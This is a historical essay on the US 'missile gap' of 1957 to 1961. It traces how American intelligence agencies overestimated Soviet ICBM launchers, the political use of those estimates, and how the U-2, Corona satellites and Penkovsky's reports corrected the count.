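The forecast came in NIE 11-8-59, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960), which the agencies approved on 9 February 1960. Edward Proctor of the CIA did most of the work on the estimate. The agencies now counted missiles on launchers instead of missiles alone, and tried to estimate the force the Soviets would probably build instead of one they could build.

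American estimators began by calculating how many missiles the Soviets might want, using the best and worst missile performance consistent with the evidence. At the start of 1960, half of the "best" missiles would land within three nautical miles of the target, and half of the "worst" within five. To be very confident of severely damaging SAC's bomber bases, along with command posts and missile sites that had no protection against blast, the Soviets would need 225 of the best missiles on launchers in mid-1961, or 470 of the worst. To destroy the protected missile sites and the naval bases as well, they would need 480 of the best or 1,340 of the worst.

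The agencies saw no sign of the crash programme that the Soviets would need to field 480 missiles by mid-1961. They judged that the Soviets had a more modest aim, "a substantial deterrent and pre-emptive attack capability". This meant enough missiles to discourage an American attack, or to strike first if one seemed imminent, but it did not imply a particular number.

The agencies' estimate that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961 depended on whether they assumed one assembly plant or two. If one large plant was already operating, with output rising to 15 missiles a month and launcher construction rising to nine a month, the Soviets would have produced 230 missiles by then. Of these, 175 would be with operational units and 140 on launchers. If a second plant began deliveries six to nine months after the first, they would have produced 350 missiles and put 200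 on launchers. The agencies made no allowance for serious breakdowns or bottlenecks, although they recognised that such delays were usual. To put 200 missiles on launchers, the Soviets would have needed up to 100 launching facilities under construction at once in late 1960.

An advance copy of the conclusions, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, shows that the calculation of Soviet needs had little effect on the projection. It estimates that the Soviets would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers to attack the bomber bases and unprotected missile sites, compared with 225 to 470 in the final text, but both versions project 140 to 200 for mid-1961.

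Parkinson and Potter later compared the projections with the launcher counts that analysts eventually established for each year. The last two columns of this table show the error in the agencies' joint projection.

| Date | Agencies' projection | Air Force projection | Actual launchers | Projection as a multiple of actual | Launchers too many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 | 9 | 31 |
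| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 | 35–50 | 136–196 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 | 7–9 | 212–312 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 | 4–5 | 259–359 |

The proportional error was by far the largest for mid-1961, the date that worried the agencies most. They thought 1961 would be the Soviets' best opportunity to gain a decided advantage, because after that the United States would have more missiles in protected sites and at sea. The proportional error then shrank as the second-generation SS-7 and SS-8 entered service and the real force grew, but the number of non-existent launchers in the forecasts kept rising, to around 300 by mid-1963. The forecasts for the later years look better mainly because the Soviets had begun to deploy missiles that the agencies had not yet detected when they made the forecasts.

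The figures for actual launchers also come from later American analysis, but they fit other evidence. In a later estimate in the State Department records, the agencies put the Soviet force at 105 to 120 operational launchers on 1 October 1963, three months after the last date in the table.

### What the tests could show

Most of the hard evidence came from American radars and listening posts outside the Soviet Union. They tracked test missiles and picked up telemetry, the radio signals that carry readings from a missile's instruments to engineers on the ground. CIA scientists could use this evidence to estimate a missile's range, size, weight, fuel load and accuracy. The weight of the nose cone gave some idea of the warhead's power.

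This evidence improved as the Soviets flew more tests. In August 1958 the agencies thought the missile carried a warhead of about 2,000 pounds, or possibly 5,000. In the State Department's 1960 *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, after two long flights into the Pacific, they put the warhead at 6,000 pounds and the range at about 6,500 nautical miles. They were less sure of the missile's accuracy, for which they relied heavily on American experience with similar equipment.

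The tests still revealed almost nothing about production or deployment. In the same 1960 estimate, the agencies admitted that an "exhaustive re-examination" had failed to establish a production rate or identify any launch site outside the test range. They still believed that the Soviets were producing the missile in series. Testing had been under way since 1957, had generally gone well, and had accelerated since early 1959. The agencies thought this made Khrushchev's claim about production more credible, although successful tests showed only that the Soviets could begin production.

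Sherman Kent, who chaired the CIA's Board of National Estimates, dictated a note dated 14 February 1961 to help Dulles prepare for briefings to Congress. The unpublished draft is among the papers that Stoertz collected in the CIA file. Kent wrote that the agencies stood on "reasonably firm ground" on development, testing and performance, but that the evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no numbers at all, but he thought the agencies had to because the ICBM was the one threat to the United States that it could not counter.

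Stoertz defends the estimators on the same grounds, and adds that American defence planners were pressing for figures. He had some reason to be kind to the estimators, because he had taken part in the work and the CIA wanted his paper for possible use with a new administration. But he also says that they "grossly overestimated" the Soviet force.

Kent's argument explains why the agencies gave numbers, but not why they gave such a narrow range. If the evidence was as poor as he said, a range of ten to 200 launchers for mid-1961 would have described their knowledge better than 140 to 200. Even for the low figure of 140, the agencies assumed that a large plant was already operating and that everything would go smoothly.

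### The search for launch sites

Early in 1960 Dulles ordered a new study of the evidence on Soviet missile deployment, partly to settle a dispute over a long list of suspected launch sites that the Air Force had kept largely to itself. A working group from several agencies examined about 95 places and reported in April. It confirmed one ICBM launch site, the test range at Tyuratam. It rated no others probable, four possible (including Plesetsk and Polyarnyy Ural) and twelve undetermined, and it judged the rest doubtful or ruled them out. An analyst from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, recalls in NSA's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* that this finding contradicted the estimate from two months earlier. That estimate had projected 35 missiles on launchers by the middle of the year.

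Proctor and Inlow found the lack of evidence baffling. According to Parkinson and Potter, Proctor and Inlow had asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles and worked out what a Soviet programme of 500 missiles would involve. Inlow thought it would occupy numerous factories and hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps as many as 500,000. Activity on that scale should have left many traces, but they could find none.

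Most of the estimators did not conclude that there were few missiles, because U-2 aircraft had photographed only part of the Soviet Union and the missing sites might be elsewhere. Their rule, as Stoertz sums it up, was that a failure to find launch sites "could not be interpreted to mean absence of deployment". Intelligence officers at SAC went further and argued that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barns and monasteries.

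The estimators' rule was sound for a handful of launchers. Plesetsk, which the group rated only as possible, really was a missile base. But the rule works much less well for a large force. Suppose that American photographs covered a fifth of the areas where the Soviets might put missiles, and that the bases were scattered at random. The photographs would have an 80 percent chance of missing a single base, but only about a 1 percent chance of missing all of 20 bases. This assumes that the photographs were recent enough to show construction, and many were not, because Eisenhower had stopped the flights for sixteen months. Even so, finding nothing in 1960 was a reason to lower the estimate sharply, though not to zero.

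The Army's intelligence chief made this argument in a footnote to the next estimate, of August 1960. He said that much of the direct evidence consisted of "negative indications", and that rejecting it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". He also saw no sign that the Soviets had built more ICBMs than they needed for testing.

### Three programmes in August 1960

The agencies could not agree on a single projection in NIE 11-8-60, which they approved on 1 August. Its conclusions, in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, describe three illustrative programmes:

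| Programme | Launchers by mid-1963 | Who thought it most likely |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | Dulles, as Director of Central Intelligence |
| B | 700 | Air Force |
| C | 200 | Army and Navy |

The intelligence chiefs of the State Department and the Joint Staff expected something between Programmes A and B, as did the Defense Department's representative for special operations. The Soviets had 91 launchers by mid-1963, so even Programme C's figure was more than double the actual number.

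The agencies now conceded that their calculations of Soviet needs depended too heavily on assumptions to support an estimate. They fell back on indirect evidence: Soviet strategic ideas, Soviet production practices and their own "sense of the tempo" of the programme. This evidence could not settle the dispute, and the participants attached 36 dissenting footnotes. In April the CIA had assigned about 30 analysts under Proctor to the problem full time, but none of their studies was ready. The agencies had also lost their best source in May, when the Soviets shot down a U-2 and U-2 flights over the country ended.

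Programmes A and B differed little in the near term, and the choice between them mattered much less to American security than the choice between either and C. Under both A and B, the Soviets could destroy the main American cities before the end of 1960 and threaten SAC's bases at the start of 1961. They could be confident of severely damaging most of those bases in one salvo by about the middle of 1961 under B, or late that year under A. Under Programme C they could destroy the cities at some time in 1961, but the agencies saw no comparable threat to the bombers.

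### Did the services bend the figures?

Bird and Bird think it unsurprising that the worst exaggerations came from the Air Force, the service most likely to benefit from them. A large Soviet missile force, like the supposed bomber fleet before it, was an argument for a bigger Air Force. Lower estimates suited the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money. The services split in the same way over bombers. In the February 1960 estimate, the Air Force expected the Soviets to have 200 heavy bombers in mid-1964, the Army expected 75, and the agreed figure was 120.

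The pattern is hard to attribute to chance, but it explains only part of the error. In the August 1960 estimate, the Air Force expected about 200 launchers in mid-1961, and the Army and Navy expected about 50. (Kaplan places the low figures in the February estimate, but the two services then still accepted the range of 140 to 200 and leaned toward the bottom of it.) The Air Force figure was about four times the Army and Navy figure. But even the lower figure was more than twelve times the real number, so the agencies would have greatly overestimated the Soviet force without the Air Force.

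Agencies that had no missiles to buy also made high estimates. The State Department's intelligence chief leaned toward the upper end of the range in both 1960 estimates. The CIA had done much to show that the bomber gap did not exist, yet its director chose Programme A, which was much closer to the Air Force view for 1961 than to the Army's. No service had dissented from the figure of 500 in December 1957, though the Army questioned the missile's range and the Joint Staff questioned the purpose of the first tests. Even in February 1960, the Air Force's figure of 185 launchers for mid-1961 fell within the range that everyone accepted, and the large disagreements concerned 1962 and later.

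The agencies all believed that the Soviets badly wanted a large ICBM force and would build one as soon as they could. They had some reason to think so, since the Soviets had cut back their bombers, presumably in favour of missiles, and had already developed several good shorter-range ones. Khrushchev also kept saying that ICBMs were in production. But the estimators assumed that Moscow would mass-produce its first ICBM, and did not know that it had chosen to wait for a better one. By Stoertz's count, the CIA consulted 40 missile experts from industry, universities and elsewhere in government in 1958 and 1959, but they did not correct the mistake.

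Suspicion of the Army's and Navy's motives also contributed to the overestimates. According to Kaplan, few people in the CIA or the Air Force took the two services' low figures seriously, partly because both had an obvious budgetary interest in them. Naval intelligence also had a poor record, since its head had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb. But the low figures were the closest to the truth, and the Army had argued for them on the grounds that nobody had found the missiles.

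## The missile gap in American politics, 1957 to February 1961

American estimates of Soviet missile strength were secret, but by 1960 the "missile gap" was a standard charge in the presidential campaign. The public heard about it through leaks, newspaper columns and speeches, often from people who had seen only the Air Force's figures. President Eisenhower doubted there was a gap, but he kept his best evidence secret, and his intelligence agencies were still forecasting one.

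### The Gaither report

In April 1957 the National Security Council ordered several studies related to a proposal for shelters against nuclear attack. One went to a panel under H. Rowan Gaither, a former president of the Ford Foundation. More than ninety people took part, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The panel's report, *Deterrence & Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), covered much more than shelters. The panel delivered it on 7 November, four days after the Soviets launched their second Sputnik. Its main warning, as Fred Kaplan summarised it at a 2011 forum, was that within a few years a surprise missile attack might leave the United States unable to retaliate in strength (JFK Library, *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*).

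According to the National Guardian (1958), a left-wing weekly, several members wanted to publish the report "to alert the people", but Eisenhower overruled them and stamped it top secret. News of it spread anyway. Time's *The Price of Life* describes reporters tracing rumours of a "mysterious report" back to the panel. On 25 November the White House belatedly confirmed that the group existed, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Attack Defences*. The *Washington Post* published an outline of the contents on 20 December, and the *New York Herald Tribune* followed two days later.

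Eisenhower's spokesman, James Hagerty, replied that claims then circulating were "completely contrary to the report", as New Zealand's The Press (1957) quoted him. Readers could not check this because the report stayed secret until January 1973. The New York Times got it released by appealing to a committee chaired by Eisenhower's son John.

Dulles (1957), in *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence (Dulles) to the Executive Secretary*, compared the panel's report with his own testimony to a Senate subcommittee that November. He found that, with a few exceptions, he had already told the senators everything significant in the report about Soviet capabilities. In a National Security Council record on the website of ICAAD, Vice President Nixon argued that the government could safely release the report's recommendations, most of which had already appeared in the *Post*. But he thought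 releasing its "timetable", presumably its dates for the growing Soviet threat, would have a dangerous effect on allies and other nations.

### Symington, Alsop and the Air Force figures

Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator from Missouri who hoped to run for president, had been Secretary of the Air Force under President Truman. In the summer of 1958 a former aide, Thomas Lanphier, told him that the CIA was undercounting Soviet ICBM tests. Lanphier, a celebrated wartime pilot with good contacts in the Air Force, worked for Convair, which made the American Atlas ICBM and could expect to sell more of them if the Soviet programme was large. Kaplan tells the story in the chapter that Bird and Bird reprint.

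Symington took the complaint to Allen Dulles in late July and brought Lanphier to a second meeting on 6 August. Dulles had an interagency committee investigate, and it found that the Soviets had fired six ICBMs, four of which had apparently landed in the target area. The committee suspected that Lanphier's sources had also counted shorter-range missiles, which the American radar in Turkey could track as well.

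Lanphier did not believe the count of six tests. In Convair's experience a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready for use, so he reasoned that a country about to deploy a hundred ICBMs must have fired more than six. He was right that the two figures were inconsistent, but the mistake was in the forecast of a hundred missiles rather than the count of tests.

On 29 August Symington gave Eisenhower a letter warning that the intelligence agencies were misleading him. Eisenhower replied that Symington's informants in the Air Force could not know everything that people higher up knew. According to Kaplan, he was thinking of the U-2 flights and the radar in Turkey, but he mentioned neither.

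The columnist Joseph Alsop took the charge to a much larger audience. At the 2011 forum, the historian Timothy Naftali said that the Air Force had deliberately leaked its estimates, and that Alsop and others had relied on the ones with the wildest assumptions. According to *Missile gap*, an online encyclopedia article, Alsop wrote of as many as 1,500 Soviet missiles by 1963, against 130 American ones. In February 1960, the agencies jointly projected 450 to 650 Soviet missiles for mid-1963, including those not on launchers.

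Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, made a more respectable case for the fear in "The Delicate Balance of Terror", which *Foreign Affairs* published in January 1959. He argued that the test was whether American forces could strike back after a Soviet attack, not how many missiles each side had. This framed the problem better than Symington had, but the answer still depended on how many missiles the Soviets would have. RAND got its figures from the Air Force, and after 1958 the CIA stopped sending the national estimates to contractors. Kaplan points out that RAND's analysts thought they were being cautious when they assumed an attack by only 150 or 250 missiles. They did not know that some agencies expected as few as 50.

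A newspaper reader in 1959 could therefore find a former Air Force secretary, a well-connected columnist and a civilian strategist all warning of the same danger. Much of their information came from a single source, so their agreement was weaker confirmation than it seemed. Those spreading the warning also had reasons to accept this information, since the Air Force wanted more bombers and missiles, Convair wanted contracts, and the Democrats wanted an issue to use against Eisenhower, a popular general. Many were still sincere. Gene Poteat, who worked on missile guidance at Bell Telephone Laboratories before he joined the CIA, recalled at the forum that people in the industry really believed the Soviets had outgunned the United States.

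All this helped Khrushchev, because his boasts were vague about numbers and Americans supplied them. A senator who had run the Air Force was also harder to dismiss than a boastful Soviet leader. Khrushchev may have known what the American agencies believed. John Prados, another historian at the forum, said Moscow had recruited William Whalen, an American Army officer with access to the national estimates, but he gave no example of Khrushchev using this information.

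### Kennedy's "years of the gap"

John F. Kennedy, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, was running for re-election when he took up the subject in the Senate on 14 August 1958 (*Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*). He took the idea of a "missile-lag period" from James Gavin, a recently retired Army general, and put its most critical years at 1960 to 1964. He said America was about to lose its nuclear superiority, and compared this to England's loss of Calais in 1558.

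Kennedy proposed a "deterrent ratio". It compared the sum of Soviet striking power, Soviet defences and the vulnerability of American forces with the sum of American striking power, American defences and the vulnerability of the Soviet Union. The nuclear stalemate would hold only if the first sum was no greater than the second. He admitted that this was "somewhat oversimplified", and he gave no units or values for the six terms, so the ratio could not be calculated. It covered bombers and submarines, which a simple count of ICBMs left out. But his conclusion that the ratio would probably turn heavily against the United States relied on a forecast that the Soviets would have several times as many missiles.

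Kennedy thought a direct attack might be the greatest danger but not the most likely. The Soviets could use their missiles as a shield while they advanced through small wars, subversion and "the vicious blackmail of our allies". This was close to what Khrushchev hoped to achieve with his missile claims, and three months later Khrushchev made his demands over Berlin. Anyone who accepted Kennedy's argument had more reason to take such threats seriously.

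Kennedy wanted more tankers to refuel SAC's bombers, more transport for limited wars, and faster work on two new missiles, the submarine-launched Polaris and the solid-fuel Minuteman ICBM. He blamed the delay on Eisenhower, who he said had put "fiscal security ahead of national security".

### The hearing of 29 January 1960

The administration itself had given the idea of a missile gap some official support. In 1959 the Secretary of Defense, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many ICBMs as the United States. Time's *What About the Missile Gap?* explains why he was not alarmed. SAC's bombers could already "destroy everything", so it seemed wasteful to match the Soviets with first-generation missiles when Polaris and Minuteman were on the way. This policy was reasonable, but the magazine warned that even a three-to-one gap could shake America's allies without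 any missiles being fired, and McElroy's figure helped the Democrats.

In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, told a House committee that there was no missile gap. He explained that the agencies were now estimating what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, suspected that officials had changed the measure to get a lower estimate. On 29 January he called Dulles before two Senate committees to explain "why the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed".

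The CIA historians Parkinson and Potter call the session the roughest missile-gap proceeding on record. Dulles said his analysts could now see more of the Soviet programme. He reported 21 successful long-range firings, 15 of them in 1959, and said about a fifth of all tests had failed after launch. He estimated that the Soviets had "a few, say ten" missiles ready for use. Symington asked about failures before launch, and whether Dulles was withholding the number or did not have it. Dulles said the sources on failures were sensitive, then conceded that the CIA learned little about rockets that never left the pad.

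The senators were right to distrust the switch from estimating Soviet capacity to estimating Soviet intentions, because the agencies had no more direct evidence of intentions than of capacity. But the senators suspected that the new figures were too low, when they were far too high.

Prados gives a different account of the hearing, in which Dulles refused to discuss the estimate, Symington asked him to divide 36 by 12, and the *New York Times* reported the next day that the head of the CIA had conceded a three-to-one Soviet lead. This is doubtful because Parkinson and Potter, who cite the top-secret transcript, say Dulles presented the projections himself with a chart. The story may be a confused memory of McElroy's ratio.

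### What Eisenhower could have said

Photographs were only one reason for Eisenhower's doubts. When the charges spread in 1958, he asked his staff secretary, Brigadier General Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had become of the bomber gap. Goodpaster reviewed the old estimates and found that the analysts had assumed, among other things, a second Bison factory that the Soviets never built. By Kaplan's account, this made Eisenhower confident that he could resist the new alarm.

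Eisenhower told Congress nothing about the U-2. Kaplan says that not even the chairman of the Armed Services Committee knew of it. The Soviets knew about the flights over their territory and had protested vigorously, so the secrecy mainly kept the flights from Americans and their allies. It still had a purpose, because boasting about the flights would have humiliated Khrushchev and might have forced Eisenhower to stop them.

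Eisenhower could have shown the U-2 photographs to a few congressional leaders in confidence. He could have explained in public how much the estimates depended on assumptions about factories that nobody had seen. He could also have said more about American bombers and submarines without exposing any spying. After the Soviets shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960, the programme was no longer secret, and he could have described what its pilots had found.

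None of this would have settled the argument. The photographs left too many gaps to disprove a large Soviet force, and the official estimates would have hurt Eisenhower even more. The February 1960 estimate projected that by mid-1961 the Soviet Union would have at least twice as many ICBMs as the 65 in the American plans of 1957. Eisenhower's judgement was better than his agencies' forecast, but publishing the forecast would have seemed to prove his critics right.

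His silence made his denials hard to believe. Symington and his allies, who had seen the Air Force figures, thought that officials who denied the gap must be either dishonest or foolish. His silence may also have caused his party to lose the White House. According to the AbeBooks summary of a book by the historian Christopher Preble, Kennedy owed his victory largely to his skill in exploiting fears of the gap. That is hard to establish, because Kennedy won the popular vote by less than 0.2 percentage points, a margin so small that almost any issue could have made the difference.

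### What Kennedy knew

Early in 1960 Kennedy told the Senate, "We are facing a gap on which we are gambling with our survival." Symington went further and said that "a very substantial missile gap does exist". But at other times Kennedy said that the evidence allowed no certainty either way, and that he preferred to "err on the side of security".

Some writers think Kennedy knew there was no missile gap. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *High Noon* (2012) says he "knew this all along" because the CIA, SAC and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had briefed him. Reeves, in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, says CIA briefers told Kennedy during the campaign that there was no gap.

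The best evidence of what Dulles told Kennedy is a letter Dulles wrote to Eisenhower in August 1960, which Day quotes at length in *Of myths and missiles*. Dulles had briefed Kennedy for a little over two hours on 23 July, on subjects that ranged from Berlin to the Congo and included Soviet missiles and long-range bombers. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles replied that this was a question for the Defense Department, so he told Kennedy only about the Soviet side. Day concludes that Kennedy was not ignorant of the intelligence, but that he could legitimately side with the Air Force while so much of the Soviet Union remained unseen.

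The letter, as Day quotes it, does not give the figures Dulles used, but the estimates of the time make it unlikely that he told Kennedy there would be no gap. The February projection was still in force, and nine days after the briefing Dulles endorsed a forecast of 400 Soviet launchers by mid-1963. Day writes that CIA analysts put the Soviet force at no more than a dozen ICBMs. That fits their estimate of the missiles then in service, but they expected the Soviets to have many more later.

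An honest briefing in July 1960 would therefore have told Kennedy that the Soviets had about ten ICBMs and would probably have well over a hundred within a year. Prados counts about a dozen American ICBMs at the start of 1960. On those figures, Symington was wrong to say that a large gap already existed, but Kennedy's warning of a coming gap matched the official forecast. If SAC did brief Kennedy, the briefing probably made him more worried, because SAC's intelligence officers had the highest estimate of the Soviet force.

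The charge of dishonesty is stronger for the weeks after the election. Jerome Wiesner, a scientist who had advised Eisenhower, told Kennedy during the transition that the gap was a fiction. In his last message to Congress, in January 1961, Eisenhower called the bomber gap a fiction and said that the missile gap "shows every sign of being the same". According to Reeves, Eisenhower also told Kennedy on 19 January, the day before the inauguration, that the missile gap was a fiction, and pointed to Polaris as an "invulnerable" weapon. Kennedy had good reason to listen to both men, but they were giving him informed opinions, and the intelligence agencies had not yet changed their estimates.

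### McNamara talks to the press

On the evening of 6 February 1961 the new Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, invited Pentagon reporters to his office. He had come from the Ford Motor Company and did not know the press conventions. Reeves writes that McNamara thought he was speaking off the record, but the rules allowed reporters to print what he said if they did not name him.

Accounts of what McNamara said differ. In Time's *The Missile Gap Flap*, written that month, he said the Soviets probably had no more ICBMs than the United States, but did not deny that they might pull ahead over the next three years. He said the important thing was to avoid a "destruction gap". In Reeves's much later version, he said any gap was heavily in America's favour. Time's version is more likely to be accurate, because it is closer to the event and better fits what McNamara could have known.

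The next day, newspapers announced in their headlines that there was no missile gap. The White House delayed its regular press briefing by an hour and a half while Kennedy and his advisers decided how to respond. His press secretary, Pierre Salinger, then called the stories "absolutely wrong". At a news conference on 8 February (*The President's News Conference*, 1961), Kennedy spoke as if McNamara's session might not have happened ("if such a meeting took place"). He said that the Defense Department had not finished its studies and that it would be "premature" to judge whether there was a gap. Republicans were delighted. Time reported that their party newspaper called the gap the "grand deception of the 1960 campaign".

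McNamara was ahead of the agencies, which did not sharply cut their estimate of current Soviet strength until September. He and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, had access to the national estimates and the information behind them. In an interview for WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, Gilpatric recalled that by February or March they had decided the missile gap was "a hundred and 80 degrees off". By then two satellites had brought back film, but it covered too little of the Soviet Union to rule out a large missile force.

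McNamara also had WSEG-50, a Pentagon evaluation of strategic weapons that did not depend on counting Soviet missiles. Its analysts had briefed him on 26 January. According to the Office of the Historian, they concluded that the United States should be able to keep a strong retaliatory force even against threats "larger by far than any indicated by intelligence estimates". This supported his remark about a "destruction gap" however many missiles the Soviets had. He therefore had good grounds for saying that nobody had found a missile gap, but he could not prove that there was none.

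Reeves says that Kennedy was lying on 8 February. Kennedy's statement that the studies were incomplete was true, but it also suited him, because he had campaigned on the gap and wanted to spend more on defence. Within months Congress approved two supplements that together raised the defence budget by more than 15 per cent, and Preble argues that the administration kept the myth alive to justify them. In a later taped conversation, McNamara blamed the myth on emotional but patriotic people in the Pentagon, and Kennedy joked that he was one of those who had spread it, "a patriotic and misguided man".

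The administration soon had a practical reason to correct the impression Kennedy had helped create. In *Memorandum From the Director of the United States Information Agency (Murrow)*, Murrow told Gilpatric and the president's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, that "substantial numbers of opinion leaders abroad believe the U.S. is behind". He wanted the government to persuade enemies, allies and neutrals that the United States was strong, and expected this to take a long time.

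## How satellites and a spy corrected the count, 1960 to September 1961

In June 1961 the American intelligence agencies still believed that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 operational ICBM launchers. In September they cut the figure to between 10 and 25. Satellite photographs were the main reason, but the agencies also had better data on Soviet missile tests and reports from Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence. The new figure was still too high, since the Soviets had only four launchers that summer, but it was low enough to rule out a missile gap.

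### What the U-2 found and missed

The U-2 was most useful over places that analysts already had a reason to photograph. On 5 August 1957, a pilot searching along a railway line in Kazakhstan photographed the Tyuratam test range in the distance. Another pilot flew directly over it on 28 August, two days after the Soviets announced their ICBM test, and brought back clear pictures of the whole site. The U-2 also covered Kapustin Yar, the test site for shorter-range missiles. But as Bird and Bird point out, its pilots never photographed most of the areas where the Soviets might have deployed ICBMs.

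CIA analysts measured this shortfall in a report of 11 July 1960, since declassified (CIA 1995). American aircraft had photographed about 7.5 per cent of Soviet land between January 1959 and June 1960. The analysts judged 45 per cent of the country unsuitable for missile bases, and had photographs of 13.6 per cent of the rest. The photographs covered only 3.6 per cent of the eight priority areas where the analysts thought bases were most likely, and five of those areas had not been photographed at all.

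The analysts also estimated how much travellers had seen. Foreigners had ridden along about 35 per cent of the Soviet railway network in those eighteen months, but often in the dark or in bad weather. They could usually see out of only one side of the train, and security men harassed them near sensitive places. The analysts therefore credited them with useful observations along only about 7 per cent of the network.

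Railways mattered because the R-7 was too big to travel far by road. On 18 August 1960 a committee that chose reconnaissance targets issued a list of 32 top priorities, many of which were stretches of railway. Its chairman, James Reber, admitted that the agencies had relatively little firm evidence for most of the targets and had picked them largely by deduction.

Francis Gary Powers was due to photograph two of the most promising places, Plesetsk and Yur'ya, a town several hundred miles north-east of Moscow, on the flight that ended in his capture in May 1960. Parkinson and Potter think he would have found launch sites at both. They also think analysts could have matched Yur'ya with a new launch area at Tyuratam and realised that the Soviets were preparing for a second type of ICBM. This may be optimistic, because construction at Yur'ya began in late 1959 at the earliest, so there might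 have been little to see. The agencies did not make the connection until the summer of 1961.

### Film from orbit

Corona, the first American photographic reconnaissance satellite programme, returned its first film 110 days after Powers was shot down. The CIA and the Air Force had run it together since 1958 and had disguised it as a scientific satellite series called Discoverer. Kenneth Greer describes how Corona worked in a 1973 internal history, in the same CIA volume.

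A Thor rocket carried an upper stage called the Agena into a low orbit that passed near the poles. The Agena's camera scanned from side to side across the satellite's path and photographed the ground in successive strips. The ground passed beneath at about five miles a second, so a mechanism in the camera compensated for the movement to keep the pictures from smearing. The exposed film wound into a capsule. At the end of the mission, the Agena tilted downward and released the capsule. Small rockets spun the capsule to keep it steady, and a larger one slowed it enough to fall out of orbit. It then shed its heat shield and opened a parachute. Near Hawaii, an aircraft flew across the top of the parachute and tried to catch it with a hook that hung below the plane. If the crew missed, the capsule could float until a ship reached it.

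Almost every step went wrong at first. The Air Force and the CIA launched twelve rockets between February 1959 and June 1960 and recovered no film. Eight carried cameras, and four of those failed to reach orbit. In the vacuum of orbit, the acetate film tore and jammed the cameras, until Eastman Kodak produced a polyester film that did not tear. One capsule probably came down near Spitsbergen, in the Arctic, because of a programming error. Another went into a higher orbit because its rocket fired in the wrong direction. Richard Bissell, who managed the programme for the CIA, found it heartbreaking that the engineers never got the hardware back. They had to work out the fault from radio signals, and they found out that they had guessed wrong only when the next satellite failed.

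On 18 August 1960 the United States launched Discoverer XIV with 20 pounds of film. The next day, after 17 orbits, Captain Harold Mitchell's aircrew caught the returning capsule in midair on their third pass. The film covered about a million square miles of the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, more than all 24 U-2 flights over the Soviet Union combined.

The satellite covered so much ground because it crossed communist territory seven times in little more than a day, and from over a hundred miles up its camera could photograph a wide band of country on each pass. A U-2 pilot could photograph only the land on either side of a single route, and Eisenhower had allowed few U-2 flights because each one risked a Soviet protest or worse.

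The satellite pictures were much less detailed than the U-2's. The CIA's index of the August photographs gives their average resolution as 20 to 30 feet, so analysts could not pick out a truck, and a missile would have been a smudge at best. Cloud hid some of the ground, and static electricity and light leaks streaked the film. But analysts could look for traces of the large-scale construction a missile base required. Along one railway in northern Russia they listed new spurs, new roads and scarred ground. They identified 64 airfields and 26 new anti-aircraft missile sites in the August film, but no ICBM base.

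Progress after that was slow. By early August 1961 the programme had launched 17 camera satellites and got usable pictures from four of them, in August and December 1960 and in June and July 1961. The December film included Plesetsk, the only real ICBM base. Analysts suspected it was one and wrote a special study of the site, but they did not firmly identify it until another satellite photographed it in 1962.

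### What Penkovsky reported

Penkovsky made contact with the CIA and British intelligence in August 1960 and first met officers from both services in April 1961. The CIA circulated his main statement on ICBMs in a report dated 16 May. According to Parkinson and Potter, he called the missile gap a hoax. He said, correctly, that Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a tremendous ICBM programme when the Soviet Union had almost nothing. But he also warned, again correctly, that it would eventually have many missiles, because a one-party state could direct the whole economy toward building them.

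The agencies did not lower their estimate on Penkovsky's word alone. He had no count of launchers, and much of what he knew about the ICBMs seems to have come from conversations with senior officers. Intelligence services also have to consider that a volunteer may be a plant. Moscow could have sent someone to lull the Americans by saying that it had few missiles, although this would have made little sense while Khrushchev was publicly claiming the opposite.

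There is little sign, however, that the analysts thought Penkovsky was lying. Three weeks after his report, they put a very similar one in a footnote to the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the national estimate of 7 June. They did not name the source but said the information came through secret channels that had been reliable before. According to the footnote, several Soviet officers who worked with missiles said their government exaggerated each success to support its pretence of having "hundreds" of ICBMs, a claim they called "idle talk" for the present.

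The agencies could believe all of this and still keep their estimate, because an officer's denial that the Soviets had hundreds of missiles did not rule out 50 or 100. To lower the figure further, the agencies needed evidence about particular places.

Penkovsky's report did affect how some analysts saw their earlier work. It made Inlow, who had been baffled by the lack of launch sites in 1960, recognise that the evidence for Soviet production and deployment "really hadn't been much". Penkovsky also photographed secret documents at a missile and artillery headquarters and at a military academy. Analysts learned from these how the Soviets organised their missile units and how the units prepared to fire.

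### The June estimate

In June the agencies thought that the 50 to 100 Soviet launchers were probably spread over 10 to 15 complexes, each with its own support base. They had investigated about 100 suspected areas and dismissed all but about a dozen, but had not positively identified an ICBM launch site at any of those. Either their coverage was too poor to find the bases, or the Soviets had built very few. "At present, we cannot be sure which is the case," they wrote in the CIA text. They based their figure mainly on their "sense of the tempo" of the programme and a judgement about how much they had probably missed.

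This left plenty of room for disagreement:

| Agency | Estimate in June 1961 | Estimate in September 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint estimate | 50–100 | 10–25 |
| State Department | 75–125 | Accepted joint estimate |
| Army and Navy | "A few" | Accepted joint estimate |
| Air Force | At least 120 | About 50 |
| Launchers by later count | 4 | 4 |

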